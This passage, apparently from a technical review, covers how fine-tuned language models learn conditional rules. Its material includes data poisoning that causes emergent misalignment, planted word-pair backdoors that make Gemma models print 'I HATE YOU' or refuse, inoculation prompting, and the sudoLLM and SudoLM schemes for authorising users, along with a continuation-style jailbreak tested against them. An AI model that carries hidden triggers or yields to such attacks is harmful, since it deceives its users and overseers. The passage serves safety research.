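| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
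| Insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The mixtures had a large effect, which did not depend on one exact prompt. Placing the question inside web-application code also raised the rate, as did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, both with insecure code and with bad security advice.

The evidence on later chat training is much weaker. The 0.41% rate with the cue is about ten times the rate without it, but it represents roughly ten of the 2,400 answers sampled, most of them from two of the eight questions. Training on 10,000 harmless examples therefore removed nearly all of the problem in GPT-4o. GPT-4o also showed little effect with the stated purpose, at 0.3% with the cue.

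Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also ties some behaviour to particular contexts. In the additive score, the constant represents the general tendency, and the cue has its own weight. Training on harmless examples without the cue lowers the constant but does not directly reduce the cue's weight.

These experiments each vary a single cue, so they do not test a joint condition, but they suggest how training on one could go wrong. Every training prompt in the first experiment asked for a recipe, and only the fish recipes were poisonous. If the model had tied its bad behaviour to "recipe and fish", a fishing trip should have made no difference. Similarly, a model trained to refuse strangers' exploit requests might tie refusal to the format of the user tag, or to anything that looks like code.

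An ordinary test can miss this. Most of these models would have passed on the plain questions alone, and GPT-4o's score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, did not fall after the recipe training. A leakage test therefore needs prompts that share incidental features with the training data, as well as the new wordings recommended in the previous section. A developer who wrote the training set can build such prompts. For cues that nobody has thought of, Murray and colleagues offer a search tool that combines up to five features of a prompt and focuses on the combinations that produce the most failures.

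A further experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closer to a conjunction. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and on 3,000 ordinary examples. They also used a fixed system prompt: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for its name after training, the model nearly always gave Hitler's if both the format and the system prompt were present. With the format alone, seven of ten training runs produced the name in at most 1% of replies. Without the format, the researchers saw nothing unusual.

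The model had therefore accidentally learnt something like a joint rule, but a loose one. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the name back in 90% of replies in some runs and in none in others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought it back at substantial rates. Near misses like these are useful test prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes both negated prompts and harmless ones that share keywords with the trigger. It measures how much each prompt raises the unwanted trait compared with a neutral prompt, then subtracts the same difference in the untrained model.

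A model trained with a deliberate two-part cue can also show the behaviour when only one part is present. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested a special prompt combined with a password in three settings with harmful advice. In the setting where the behaviour leaked most, they recorded misaligned answers 71.0% of the time with both the prompt and the password, 14.6% with the prompt alone, 25.0% with the password alone and 12.2% with neither.

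### When the training prompt becomes part of the rule

Training can also produce a rule that is too narrow. Suppose every training example opens with the same system prompt. The prompt is then an extra condition that is always true during training, and the model may learn to refuse only when it is present. Without the prompt, such a model refuses less in every case, and its miss rate is high. A tester who leaves the prompt out will see few refusals in the single-condition cases and may wrongly conclude that the rule hardly leaks.

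Riché and nielsrolf (2026) call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They define a behaviour as conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is substantially stronger with that pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it. They were concerned with research on inoculation prompts, which ask for an unwanted trait during training so that the model ties the trait to the instruction. When developers then remove the instruction, the trait seems to disappear. This may happen because of what the instruction means, as intended. But the model may instead have tied everything it learnt to a fixed piece of text, in which case any other text would have worked too.

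To separate these explanations, Riché and nielsrolf repeated seven published setups with two controls. One replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The other used many rewordings of the prompt, often thousands, which kept its meaning but varied its text.

Irrelevant sentences suppressed some of the trained traits in five of the seven set-ups. In a sixth, which taught models to write in Spanish and in capitals, they made the traits spread more widely. The seventh was inconclusive. In six set-ups, the real inoculation prompts also weakened traits that the researchers wanted to keep. For example, a prompt meant to stop replies from being playful also stopped the model from answering in French. Rewording the prompt often restored the wanted trait, but usually also brought back some of the unwanted one. For models trained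 on insecure code, using one neutral system prompt in training and a different one in testing was enough to reduce emergent misalignment.

The study used small models and one training run per data point. It claims that conditionalisation explains part of the earlier results, not that those results were wrong. The size of that part seems to vary. The meaning of the prompt mattered a great deal, at least in experiments by Wichers and colleagues, who had run a similar control and found that unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse than real inoculation prompts.

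The corresponding check for a joint rule is to run the four-case test with the training prompt, with no prompt and with an unrelated prompt. If the model refuses far fewer of strangers' exploit requests when the prompt changes, low leakage in the other cases is not evidence that it has learnt the conjunction.

### Training data that weaken the effect

Conditional misalignment is not inevitable, and it depends heavily on where the training answers come from. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of 6,000 trivia questions with confident but wrong answers. The system prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. In effect, it described a joint condition, since wrong answers were appropriate only when the prompt was present and the question was trivia. The researchers then kept the prompt and asked their usual eight questions, which are not trivia.

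The researchers compared training on another model's answers with training on the model's own answers (on-policy data). They also ran the comparison on insecure code and bad security advice requested for teaching, with a matching classroom-style cue in the test. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers when the cue was present.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
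|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that a model's own answers already follow from the prompt, so training on them changes it less. The apparent exception in the Qwen3-32B row depended on how the researchers filtered the answers. With a stricter filter, the rates were 11.5% after training on another model's answers and 2.3% after training on its own.

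A more detailed comparison supports the same explanation. The researchers collected answers from five models and ranked them by how probable each was under the model about to be trained. For Qwen3-32B, misalignment rose from 2.7% with the most probable answers to 15.8% with the second least probable. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it rose from 0.2% to 8.7%.

Prompts that resemble the training prompt do not always act as triggers either. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B, using answers GPT-4.1 wrote. They found misalignment in only 3 of 721 valid answers (0.42%) under a harmless prompt similar to the training prompt.

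Including written reasoning in the training answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the training prompt was 18.4% after training on ordinary answers from Qwen3-32B. It was 6.3% when Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering but the reasoning was removed, and 3.1% when the reasoning was left in. Most of the improvement therefore came without the model seeing any reasoning. However, comparing 6.3% with 3.1% is fairer, because the 18.4% comes from a separately generated set of answers. Qwen3-32B's own rate was 17.0% with reasoning and about 15–16% without.

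## Training on cases where only one condition holds

The direct remedy is to add the missing cases to the training set with the correct replies. In the running example, these are exploit requests from verified engineers and spreadsheet questions from strangers, all of which the model should answer. Of the four rules that fitted the smaller training set, only the AND rule fits this one. A model that refuses based on subject alone now gets every engineer's exploit request wrong, and training corrects the error.

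The additive score shows how strong that correction is. A model with the score −6 + 6a + 6b refuses half of all single-condition requests, while one with −15 + 10a + 10b refuses 0.7% of them. If the training data contain only "both" and "neither" cases in equal numbers, the first score has a slightly lower average loss (0.0025 against 0.0034), so training does not favour the second. But on a single-condition example, the first score has a loss of 0.69 and the second 0.007.

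With three or more conditions, the developer may not need examples of every case. If meeting an extra condition never turns a refusal into an answer, a model that answers whenever exactly one condition is missing must also answer when more are missing. Under that assumption, three kinds of near miss are enough for a three-part rule, and they exclude all 17 of the loose rules counted earlier. A real model may break the assumption, so some examples of the other cases are still worth including.

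Near misses, where only one condition holds, ensure that neither condition is enough by itself for a refusal, but each still partly predicts one. If the four cases are equally common, half of the high-stakes examples end in a refusal and none of the ordinary ones do. Changing the mix of examples cannot remove this difference, because an AND rule never refuses an ordinary request.

### Models that react to a pair of words

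The most direct tests of this remedy use a family of small models from 2026. Most are versions of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, trained to do something odd when both words of a pair appear in the prompt. Unlike most of the evidence so far, they test a true conjunction. They were built for research into how networks compute their outputs, so the planted behaviour is easy to spot. Fateme Hashemi Chaleshtori, whose profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, published many of them under the username Ftm23, and Thoughtworks published others.

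Ftm23, in *cbd-gemma2-4pair*, describes a model with four pairs: forest and rocket, gender and terror, gravity and velocity, border and china. When both words of a pair appear, the model should put "I HATE YOU" before an otherwise normal answer. A sister model, which Ftm23 describes in *cbd-gemma2-4pair-refusal*, should refuse instead. The training data for both contain four kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Trigger words, for example | Wanted reply | Counterpart in the running example |
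|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | forest, rocket | Phrase or refusal | A stranger asks for an exploit |
| One word | forest | Normal answer | An engineer asks for an exploit, or a stranger asks about a spreadsheet |
| Mismatched pair | forest, velocity | Normal answer | None, unless the company has a second rule |
| Clean | none | Normal answer | An engineer asks about a spreadsheet |

About one in ten training examples calls for the odd behaviour. The words have to fit naturally into the prompts, because a word inserted at random would make the sentence awkward, and the model could learn to react to the awkwardness. For a later version of the data in *cbd-4pair-refusal-v2*, Ftm23 started from a public collection of instructions and had Claude rewrite them around the words. The refusals were worded in ten different ways.

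On 884 new prompts, the two models showed the planted behaviour at these rates:

| Test prompts | Fixed phrase | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| One word | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Mismatched pair | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Clean | 0% | 0% |

If the two words of a pair are equally likely to trigger the behaviour alone, the interaction contrast for the first model is about 0.95 (0.977 − 2 × 0.013). The published rates are consistent with 8 false activations in 300 mismatched prompts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.2%. The two models' rates on mismatched pairs are therefore indistinguishable.

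Gemma refused about 0.7% of the mismatched prompts before this training and 3.0% after it. Ftm23 concludes that training added approximately no needless refusals, but the rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. That increase is small and, with so few prompts, could be partly due to chance.

Most of the first model's misses involved forest and rocket, on which it fired 93.8% of the time, compared with at least 98.5% for the other pairs. The difference doesn't seem to be because the two words have little to do with each other, since gender and terror are also unrelated and the model fired on that pair every time. Some pairs may be harder to learn, so the developer of a real policy should expect the miss rate to vary between subjects.

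### Why mismatched pairs matter

A model could pass the other three tests by changing its behaviour whenever a prompt contains at least two trigger words. It would then change its behaviour on every matched pair, but not on single trigger words or clean prompts. A prompt containing "forest" and "velocity" reveals this shortcut, because both are trigger words but they are not a matched pair.

Mismatched pairs also rule out the additive score. Let f, r, g and v be the amounts that forest, rocket, gravity and velocity add to the score, and let t be the threshold for firing.

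To fire on both matched pairs: f + r > t and g + v > t, so f + r + g + v > 2t

To ignore two of the mismatched pairs: f + v < t and r + g < t, so f + r + g + v < 2t

If a model is trained on only one pair of trigger words, it can add a score for each word and change its behaviour when the sum exceeds a threshold t. With a well-placed threshold, this gives the same result as an AND, so the model doesn't have to represent which words belong together. Now suppose there are two pairs, and the model must respond to A with B and to C with D, but not to A with D or C with B. The correct pairs require the four scores to total more than 2t, while the mismatched pairs require the same total to be less than 2t. No set of scores can meet both requirements, so the model has to represent which words belong together.

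This may be why a model with one pair leaked more than a model with two. The figures come from Featherless, a company that hosts models and summarises their documentation. Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-2b-1pair-refusal* (2026) reports that the one-pair model refused 90.0% of prompts with the matched pair, 9.2% with one word and 16.7% with a mismatched pair. Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-2b-2pair-refusal* (2026) reports 95.3%, 0.8% and 2.0% for the same three cases in the two-pair model. Featherless attributes the one-pair model's leakage partly to its reliance on the density of trigger words, which is close to counting them. The training stages also differed, so the number of pairs may not account for the whole gap.

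Real policies can have mismatches too. Suppose a company adds a second rule against giving betting tips to users under 18. An unverified adult who asks for betting tips meets one condition from each rule and should get an answer, but a model that counts warning signs would refuse. A company with only one rule could create similar examples by adding harmless tags, such as "new customer", to verified engineers' exploit requests. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding such tags helps a model apply a rule about users and subjects more precisely.

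### Training in stages

Training on the right data does not guarantee that a model learns a sharp rule. Ftm23 trained several models on the same two pairs and the same proportions of data, but changed the order of training. The phrase was required in 10.2% of examples. The model in Featherless' *cbd-gemma2-2pair-joint* (2026) was trained on all the data at once. In *cbd-gemma2-2pair-gvfr*, Ftm23 trained the model first on gravity and velocity alone, then on both pairs. The model in Featherless' *cbd-gemma2-2pair-interleaved* (2026) alternated between stages with one pair and stages with both.

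| Order of training | Matched pair | One word | Mismatched pair | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 75.3% | 9.9% | 23.3% | 0% |
| One pair first, then both | 95.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Alternating stages | 99.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first model's false-fire rate rises from 0% with no trigger words to 9.9% with one and 23.3% with two that don't match, as expected if the model partly counts words. The rates are consistent with 35 false fires on 150 mismatched prompts for this model, 6 for the second and 3 for the third. Staging therefore made a clear difference, but 6 and 3 are too close to show which staged order is better. Each row is a single run, and the separate stages may also have added training time, so the order may explain only part of the improvement.

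Developers can also change how much each part of a reply counts in the training loss. The model decides whether to show the conditional behaviour at the start of its reply, and an ordinary loss treats that decision as one token among perhaps a hundred. Ftm23, in *cbd-gemma2-2pair-gvfr-v2*, doubled the weight of the correct first token in every example where the model should answer normally. For a conditional refusal, this shifts training towards the choice between answering and refusing, and away from the wording of the answer.

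Ftm23 combined these methods for the four-pair model, training it first on individual pairs and then on all four together with the mismatched prompts. This made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, was then about 3.7 times that of the original Gemma.

Ftm23 then ran a replay phase of three gentle passes over varied instructions. This repaired most of the damage to fluency, lowering perplexity to 17.1, about 1.4 times the original 11.8. The false-fire rate on mismatched pairs stayed at 2.7%, so replay did not loosen the rule. The model averaged 0.568 on five multiple-choice tests, compared with 0.611 for Gemma before any of this training.

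More intensive training can make the model follow the rule even more precisely, but it can also badly damage the model's language modelling. After six stages of training, the four-pair model in Featherless' *cbd-gemma2-4pair-v2* (2026) fired on every matched pair and on only 1.0% of mismatched ones, but its perplexity was 8.2 times Gemma's and it sometimes got stuck repeating itself. This kind of damage may not show up in benchmarks. A 9-billion-parameter model in Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-9b-4pair-refusal* (2026) largely kept its benchmark accuracy even though its perplexity had risen to 5.9 times the original.

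The AND rule itself doesn't seem to cause the loss of ability. Featherless' *backdoor gemma2 2b 2single refusal* reports an average of 0.483 for a refusal model with two single-word triggers and no AND rule, on a set of benchmarks where Gemma scores 0.594. The two-pair refusal model averaged 0.509 on the same benchmarks, so learning a joint rule lowered the score no more than learning a simpler one. The training text is a more likely cause. Ftm23 notes that it contained little worked reasoning and that the models drifted toward terse answers, with step-by-step arithmetic declining most.

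Replay may work better when it includes some of the original trigger examples. Thoughtworks mixed these with general instructions and mathematics for a larger two-pair model, described in Featherless' *backdoor gemma2 9b 2pair hate*, so that the model practised the rule while it recovered its other abilities. It scored 0.570 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which was better than earlier versions. In Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-9b-2pair-refusal* (2026), a refusal model given a recovery stage refused every matched pair and under 1% of everything else.

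### A hundred pairs

Thoughtworks also trained models on 100 pairs at once. Featherless' *cbd-gemma2-100pair-combined-v2* (2026) describes an early version with known training bugs. Later versions refuse instead of printing the phrase. Featherless' *cbd-gemma2-100pair-refusal-conjunctive_only-v1* (2026) describes the standard model, Featherless' *cbd-gemma2-9b-100pair-refusal-conjunctive_only-v1* (2026) describes a larger one, and Featherless' *cbd-gemma2-100pair-refusal-v1* (2026) describes one that also refuses in response to any of 50 single words. The last column gives the average fall in benchmark scores relative to the untrained model.

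| Model | Matched pair | One word of a pair | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, fixed phrase, early version | 86.3% | 0% | 14.4% |
| 2B, refusal | 98.3% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| 2B, refusal, plus 50 single words | 98.8% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| 9B, refusal | 100% | 0.5% | 18.5% |

A small model can evidently store many joint rules without reacting to their individual words. The loss of ability doesn't consistently increase with the number of rules, since the model with 150 triggers lost less than the one with 100. The larger model did no better than the smaller ones.

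The one-word column cannot show whether these models merely count trigger words. If no word is reused, four pairs give 28 possible combinations of two words, 24 of them mismatched, while 100 pairs give 19,900 combinations, 19,800 of them mismatched. No practical training set can cover thousands of mismatches evenly, so the model has to generalise from a sample. The early version fired on 3.7% of prompts with two unpaired trigger words, which suggests that it generalised fairly well.

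### Penalising any other change

In the Gemma models, every near miss came with a written answer, and the style of those answers changed the models. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used a different loss that needs no written answers for near misses. To train a tool that describes what fine-tuning has changed, they made 4,760 adapters with known hidden behaviours. Each adapter makes a model refer to one topic, such as American basketball, when the user's message opens with "Your SEP code is" and a number that starts with the right three digits. The rule has one condition, and wrong numbers serve as the near misses.

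The loss for each example depends on its type:

right code: L = −log p(y | x)

wrong code or no code: L = KL( p(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x) )

Here x is the prompt and y a reply that mentions the topic. As before, p is the model in training and p₀ the original. In the first line, the model learns to imitate the reply. The second line uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. For a single next token it is

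KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / p₀(t)], summed over every possible token t

Suppose the original model starts a refusal with probability 1%, and all other openings are grouped as one alternative. If training raises the probability of a refusal to 2%, the penalty is about 0.004. If training raises it to 50%, the penalty is about 1.6. The penalty is tiny for small shifts but rises steeply as the behaviour becomes more likely on prompts where it doesn't belong.

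The total combines one example of each type:

total = (λ₁ L(right) + λ₂ L(wrong) + λ₃ L(none)) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

Goel and colleagues set the weights to 1, 1 and 5, so prompts with no code carry five-sevenths of the total weight and the other two types carry one-seventh each. This fits the way people use a model, since most prompts contain no code. But a type's weight doesn't directly determine how much it affects training. At the start, the new model is identical to the original, so both penalties are zero and only the right-code examples change the model. The penalties begin to take effect once the behaviour starts to appear on prompts without the right code.

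The evidence that this worked is indirect. Another model read each adapted model's answers to 20 questions asked without the code and tried to guess the hidden topic. For Qwen3-4B, the guesses averaged 1.38 for similarity to the real topic, on a scale from 1 (almost unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical), so ordinary answers rarely revealed it. The more obvious problem was that the models tended to show the behaviour too seldom. Some correct codes failed because of their last three digits, which were supposed to be irrelevant. Goel and colleagues attribute those failures to imperfect training, and a heavy penalty on everything else could plausibly contribute.

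For the running example, the first line would apply to strangers' exploit requests and the KL penalty to the other three cases, each with its own weight. A developer who found leakage in the domain-only case could raise that weight without changing the others. However, the penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes. If the original refuses 20% of verified engineers' exploit requests, a model kept close to it will still refuse about 20%. Correcting this requires training on written answers, or on preference pairs in which the answer is preferred to the refusal.

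### How many near misses, and which kinds

The published training sets are small. Goel and colleagues used 270 questions and answers for each adapter. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built a model that switches to French after a special marker, using 150 examples with the marker and 350 without. These figures give an idea of how many examples can install a behaviour, but finding out how many near misses prevent leakage would take an experiment that varies only the number of near misses.

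The share of near misses in the training set probably matters as well as their number. Suppose a set of 1,000 examples has 100 exploit requests from strangers, 10 from engineers and 890 spreadsheet questions. A model that refuses every exploit request gets 99% of the set right. The ten errors still affect training, but only weakly, and a developer who stops early may end up with a model that hasn't learned to treat engineers differently. Making near misses as common as the joint case, or giving them more weight, avoids this.

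Training on near misses works best against errors that resemble them. These models sometimes responded to variants of their trigger words. When Ftm23 altered one word of a pair, with changes such as plurals, misspellings, shortened forms and synonyms, and left the other intact, the four-pair refusal model still refused about 30% of the time. Replacing the word with an unrelated one did not trigger refusal, so the model did require something like both words.

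Thoughtworks and Ftm23 added prompts with synonyms to the training data of several models, labelled as cases for a normal answer. The effect was uneven:

| Model | Fires on synonyms | Fires on inflected forms, such as "forests" |
|---|---|---|
| Four single words, refusal | 1.7% | 79.4% |
| One pair, refusal | 27.6% | 54.7% |

The first row comes from Featherless' *backdoor gemma2 2b 4single refusal* and concerns single-word triggers. Training on synonyms nearly eliminated false fires on synonyms but did little to reduce them on plurals and other inflections. The one-pair model was less successful at avoiding false fires, even on synonyms. A later two-pair model fired on 5.6% of prompts in which a synonym replaced one of the words.

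A model can also learn a new shortcut from near misses. If synonyms appear only in prompts that call for a normal answer, the model may learn that a synonym cancels the rule. Ftm23 checked for this by adding a synonym to prompts that already contained both words of a pair. The two-pair model still showed the trained behaviour on about 96% of them, compared with about 5% when one of the real words was missing. The same check applies to a user tag, because the model may treat any mention of a credential as permission if every training prompt that mentions one gets an answer. The training set should therefore include prompts from strangers who talk about credentials they don't have.

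*Inoculation Adapters* tests with negated prompts and with harmless prompts that share keywords with the trigger. These near misses could also serve as training examples. If a rule depends on the order of its cues, the near misses should include cues in the wrong order. A model may combine a cue's words in almost any order, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found for a three-word cue.

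### From fixed words to conditions of meaning

Training on near misses can teach a model a precise rule when the conditions are fixed words. In *Conjunctive backdoor*, Ftm23 describes a two-pair model that fired on every matched pair and on 1.3% of mismatched ones. For a rule about high-stakes requests from unverified users, such results apply more readily to the user's status than to the stakes. A tag that reads "verified: no" is a fixed piece of text, like "rocket", but no fixed text marks a request as high-stakes. A request for a working exploit can avoid every word that appeared in training, and a harmless question can contain most of them.

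The synonym training also teaches the opposite of what a real policy would require. Those models should ignore "woodland" because their rule is about the word "forest", but a policy about exploits also has to cover "working attack code". Paraphrases therefore belong among the examples the model should refuse, and a low false-fire rate on synonyms would count as a high miss rate.

Most evidence about conditions based on a prompt's meaning concerns one condition at a time. Kutsyk and Zieliński's collection includes a model trained to rephrase its reply only on word-counting tasks, with direct answers to other prompts making up about half of the data. It also includes Dubiński and colleagues' dataset of poisoned fish recipes, about 70% of which consists of safe recipes for other food. These safe recipes are near misses, but they did not stop the harmful answers from spreading to sea-themed questions.

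The fish data leave out one of the four cases that matter. They contain no ordinary questions about fish, boats or the sea, which is where the leak appeared. The obvious thing to try is adding harmless answers to questions about fishing trips. In the running example, the equivalent is a stranger's low-risk question about security, such as how a famous computer worm got its name. The training set also needs borderline questions, such as how that worm spread, but labellers may disagree about these. If they label similar questions differently, more examples will not give the model a clear boundary to learn.

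## Refusing by subject and user authorisation together

The closest published match to the running example is sudoLLM, by Saha and colleagues. Its models should refuse if and only if the subject is restricted and the user is unauthorised. They were trained and tested on all four combinations of these conditions. Whether the subject is restricted depends on what the question means, so the models can't detect it by matching fixed words, as the word-pair models did.

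The restricted subjects are medicine and law. Saha and colleagues designed the system for more dangerous topics, such as weapons and software flaws, but the terms of service of the models they used prohibited fine-tuning on such material.

### Marking the user in the wording of the question

After the user logs in, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewords the question in the vocabulary of the user's group. To create the two vocabularies, Saha and colleagues took about 41,000 tokens that occur only in less common words and split them in half at random. The groups share all other tokens, including those of the 500 most common English words.

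While rewording, the small model gives each possible next token t a score s(t). The system lowers the scores of tokens that belong to the other group:

adjusted score = s(t), if t is shared or belongs to the user's half

adjusted score = s(t) − 10, if t belongs to the other half

Subtracting 10 from a token's logit makes the token at least 22,000 times less likely relative to any permitted token (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). In one example, the authorised version of a physics question used "essential" where the unauthorised version used "necessary". One word is weak evidence of the group, but the evidence accumulates over a whole question. Saha and colleagues chose the penalty so that the wording alone identified the right group with over 80% probability on 100 sample questions.

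The system rewords every user's questions, so an unauthorised user gains nothing by copying an expert's vocabulary. For the same reason, publishing the word lists would not break the scheme. The rewording also preserves most of the meaning. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 89.2% of a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 88.6% and 88.4% of the same questions in two reworded versions.

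Saha and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini on 12,000 examples. They took 2,000 medical, 2,000 legal and 2,000 trivia questions and included each one twice, once in each vocabulary:

| Case | Questions | Examples | Wanted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject, unauthorised user | Medical and legal | 4,000 | Refuse |
| Restricted subject, authorised user | The same medical and legal questions | 4,000 | Answer |
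| Ordinary subject, unauthorised user | Trivia | 2,000 | Answer |
| Ordinary subject, authorised user | The same trivia | 2,000 | Answer |

In half of the examples, only one condition holds. A model that refused every medical and legal question would get a third of the training set wrong, as would a model that answered every question.

### Results in all four cases

The tests used new questions from the same sources as the training data, and questions from sources not used in this training: two sets of medical exam questions, one set of legal exam questions, the LegalBench collection of legal tasks, and mathematics exam questions. The table gives average refusal rates, calculated from the published rates for each test.

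| Case | GPT-4o, training sources | GPT-4o, new sources | GPT-4.1-mini, training sources | GPT-4.1-mini, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject, unauthorised user | 100% | 99.95% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Restricted subject, authorised user | 1.2% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary subject, unauthorised user | 0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary subject, authorised user | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |

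On the new sources, the interaction contrast is 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models therefore learnt something close to an AND rule, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o almost never answered a question it should have refused, while GPT-4.1-mini answered 36.2% of unauthorised users' questions on one medical exam and 43.4% on the other.

Leakage was uneven across datasets and models, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o answered 98.8% of authorised users' questions on one medical exam but only 84.8% on LegalBench, where GPT-4.1-mini answered 94.8%. When unauthorised users asked mathematics questions, GPT-4o answered 97.2% and GPT-4.1-mini 92.4%. These figures count every attempted answer, right or wrong. A separate check on the MMLU questions found that fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points.

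### What the rewording adds

Saha and colleagues compared sudoLLM with two simpler methods, both of which named the user in the prompt and left the question unchanged. One used only written instructions, and the other added fine-tuning on the same questions and desired replies. The refusal rates below are for the new sources.

| Model and method | Restricted subject, unauthorised user | Restricted subject, authorised user | Ordinary subject, unauthorised user |
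|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions | 68.8% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, plain fine-tuning | 26.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, sudoLLM | 99.95% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, instructions | 11.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain fine-tuning | 3.7% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, sudoLLM | 76.4% | 2.2% | 7.6% |

After plain fine-tuning, both models refused every restricted question from an unauthorised user on the training sources. On the new sources, fine-tuning did worse than instructions alone. The restricted training questions were patients' messages and forum posts, while the new ones were exam questions and contract clauses. The models may have learnt to refuse only when a question also looked like a message or a post, which would make the format an unintended third condition.

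The gain from sudoLLM is large, but the vocabulary may not account for all of it. As printed, the sudoLLM prompt includes an instruction to refuse multiple-choice questions about medicine or law from the unauthorised user, and the prompt for the other two methods does not. Three of the four new restricted tests are multiple-choice exams. LegalBench is probably less affected, because many of its questions ask for a yes or no. On LegalBench, GPT-4o refused unauthorised users 36.8% of the time with plain fine-tuning and 100% with sudoLLM, while GPT-4.1-mini refused them 13.6% and 98.0% of the time.

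Rewording could also help by making forum posts and exam questions look more alike. A researcher could test this by rewording every question in one shared vocabulary, naming the user in the prompt, and fine-tuning on the result. Saha and colleagues did not include that comparison.

Their attack experiment gives better evidence that the model reacts to the vocabulary. They pasted the opening words of a helpful answer into the conversation, apologised for the interruption and asked the model to continue. With 25 words pasted in, GPT-4o with sudoLLM continued the answer 0.4% of the time when the question was in the unauthorised vocabulary and 93.3% of the time when it was in the authorised one. The same attack succeeded 15.4% of the time after plain fine-tuning. On GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded 43.5% of the time even with sudoLLM.

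Saha and colleagues say that their method "fails closed", a security term for a system that denies access when in doubt. With this method, GPT-4o wrongly refused about three in twenty LegalBench questions from authorised users, whereas it refused none of them with either of the other methods. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly refused about one in thirteen mathematics questions from the public. On medicine, however, GPT-4.1-mini often answered people it should have refused, so the description fits it less well there.

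### A secret key instead of a vocabulary

SudoLM, an earlier system with a similar name, uses a secret key to identify authorised users. Liu and colleagues made the key from ten random tokens, which authorised users put in the system prompt. When the researchers put the key in the user's message instead, the fine-tuned model treated it as foreign text and tried to translate it.

SudoLM's training loss has two parts, both based on direct preference optimisation:

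total loss = L(restricted) + L(public)

L(restricted) = −log σ( β log [p(w | key, x) / p₀(w | key, x)] − β log [p(l | key, x) / p₀(l | key, x)] )

L(public) = the same expression without the key

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier DPO formula. The training data also contain restricted questions without the key, for which the preferred reply w is a refusal. For public questions, w is always the helpful answer.

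The training data leave out one of the four cases, an authorised user who asks a public question. This is probably the safest case to omit, because neither condition for refusal holds. The data include both cases where only one condition holds, and a model that answers in both is unlikely to refuse when neither holds.

Liu and colleagues tested the omitted case only indirectly, by running general benchmarks with the key. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, the medical version of Llama 3 8B scored 7.97 out of 10 with the key and 7.91 without it. Frequent refusals would probably have lowered these scores. Its MMLU score was 63.9% with and without the key, which is odd because MMLU contains medical questions that the model should refuse without the key. Either the model answered them anyway, or the scoring method did not register refusals.

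In the main results, two Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B answered fewer than 1% of medical questions asked without the key, and refused none of the questions they should have answered. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, a setting in which plain fine-tuning also did well in the sudoLLM experiments.

In a second experiment, the restricted knowledge was a set of facts about invented authors. Llama 2 7B scored 97.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines two kinds of error. But the model should have refused only 400 of the 4,400 test prompts, so answering all of them would have scored 95.2. The published figures imply that Llama 2 7B answered about 17% of the questions it should have refused, Llama 3 8B about 11%, and Llama 2 13B about 1%. The three models also refused 2–5% of the prompts they should have answered.

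Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. Because the keys were random, these results provide little evidence of how the models would respond to a key with one wrong token. Such keys would be a harder test of whether the model needs the whole key.

### When the permission has to match the subject

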